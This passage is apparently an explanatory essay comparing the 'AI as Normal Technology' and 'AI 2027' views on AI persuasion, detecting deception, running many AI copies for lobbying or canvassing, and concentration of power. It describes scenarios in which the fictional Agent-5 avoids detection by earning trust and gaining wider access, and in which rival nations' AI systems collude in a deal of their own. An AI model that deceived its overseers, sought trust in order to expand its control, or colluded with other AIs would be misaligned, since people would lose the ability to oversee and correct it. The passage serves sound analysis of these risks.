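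Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to catch dangerous systems early. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 avoids being caught this way by doing excellent work for people who then trust it with more. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that developers can examine a system's internal workings. Their answer depends on how well detection works, regardless of whether persuasion has a ceiling.

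If AI became superhuman at persuasion but stayed near the human level at everything else, organizations could partly protect themselves by having several people who never talk with an AI decide what it can access. If AI became far superhuman at nearly everything, a ceiling on persuasion would probably not be enough to keep it under human control. So the ceiling matters most between these two cases, when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous but still needs people's permission.

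In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in 2025, members of both camps say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and that current systems should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, someone builds and deploys AI that can do virtually everything top humans do, faster and more cheaply. Three of the people behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) expect controls other than alignment (training AI to behave as people intend) to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Neither side mentions persuasion in this part of the essay.

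### Ordinary persuasion in many copies

The AI Futures Project's point that AI systems could work fast and in many copies holds even if humans are near the ceiling in persuasion. An AI that lobbied only as well as a good human lobbyist could still do enough lobbying for a client who could never have hired enough people. The 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in *AI 2027* would allow about 750 for each of the 535 members of Congress.

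Running many copies of an AI canvasser could also remove a check on political movements. A party that wants 10,000 canvassers has to persuade 10,000 people to work for it, and some will leave if its plans become extreme. AI canvassers don't have to agree with the party, so its leaders could campaign for something few of their own supporters would defend in public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about the same loss of human cooperation when AI replaces soldiers.

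The main objection is that listeners have limited time. A member of Congress with 750 AI lobbyists requesting meetings still has only a few free hours a week, and experiments on chatbots suggest that getting people's attention costs much more than running the model. Extra copies of the AI would help more with work that doesn't need the member's attention, such as drafting amendments or preparing different arguments for every district. Laws could also require lobbyists to reveal their clients or limit how often they contact officials.

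Opponents can use copies too, and equally good AI lobbyists would partly cancel each other out, as rival campaigns do. The advantage would then go to whoever had exclusive access or much more computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, which is partly why they want powerful AI to be widely available.

Wide access is a good defence against a person or company trying to take power, because rivals would have similar tools and good reasons to resist. It is a weaker defence against AI systems with aims of their own. The AI Futures Project warns that there is no defence if both the attacker's and the defender's systems are misaligned. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems are each supposed to protect their own country from the other, but they make a deal between themselves.
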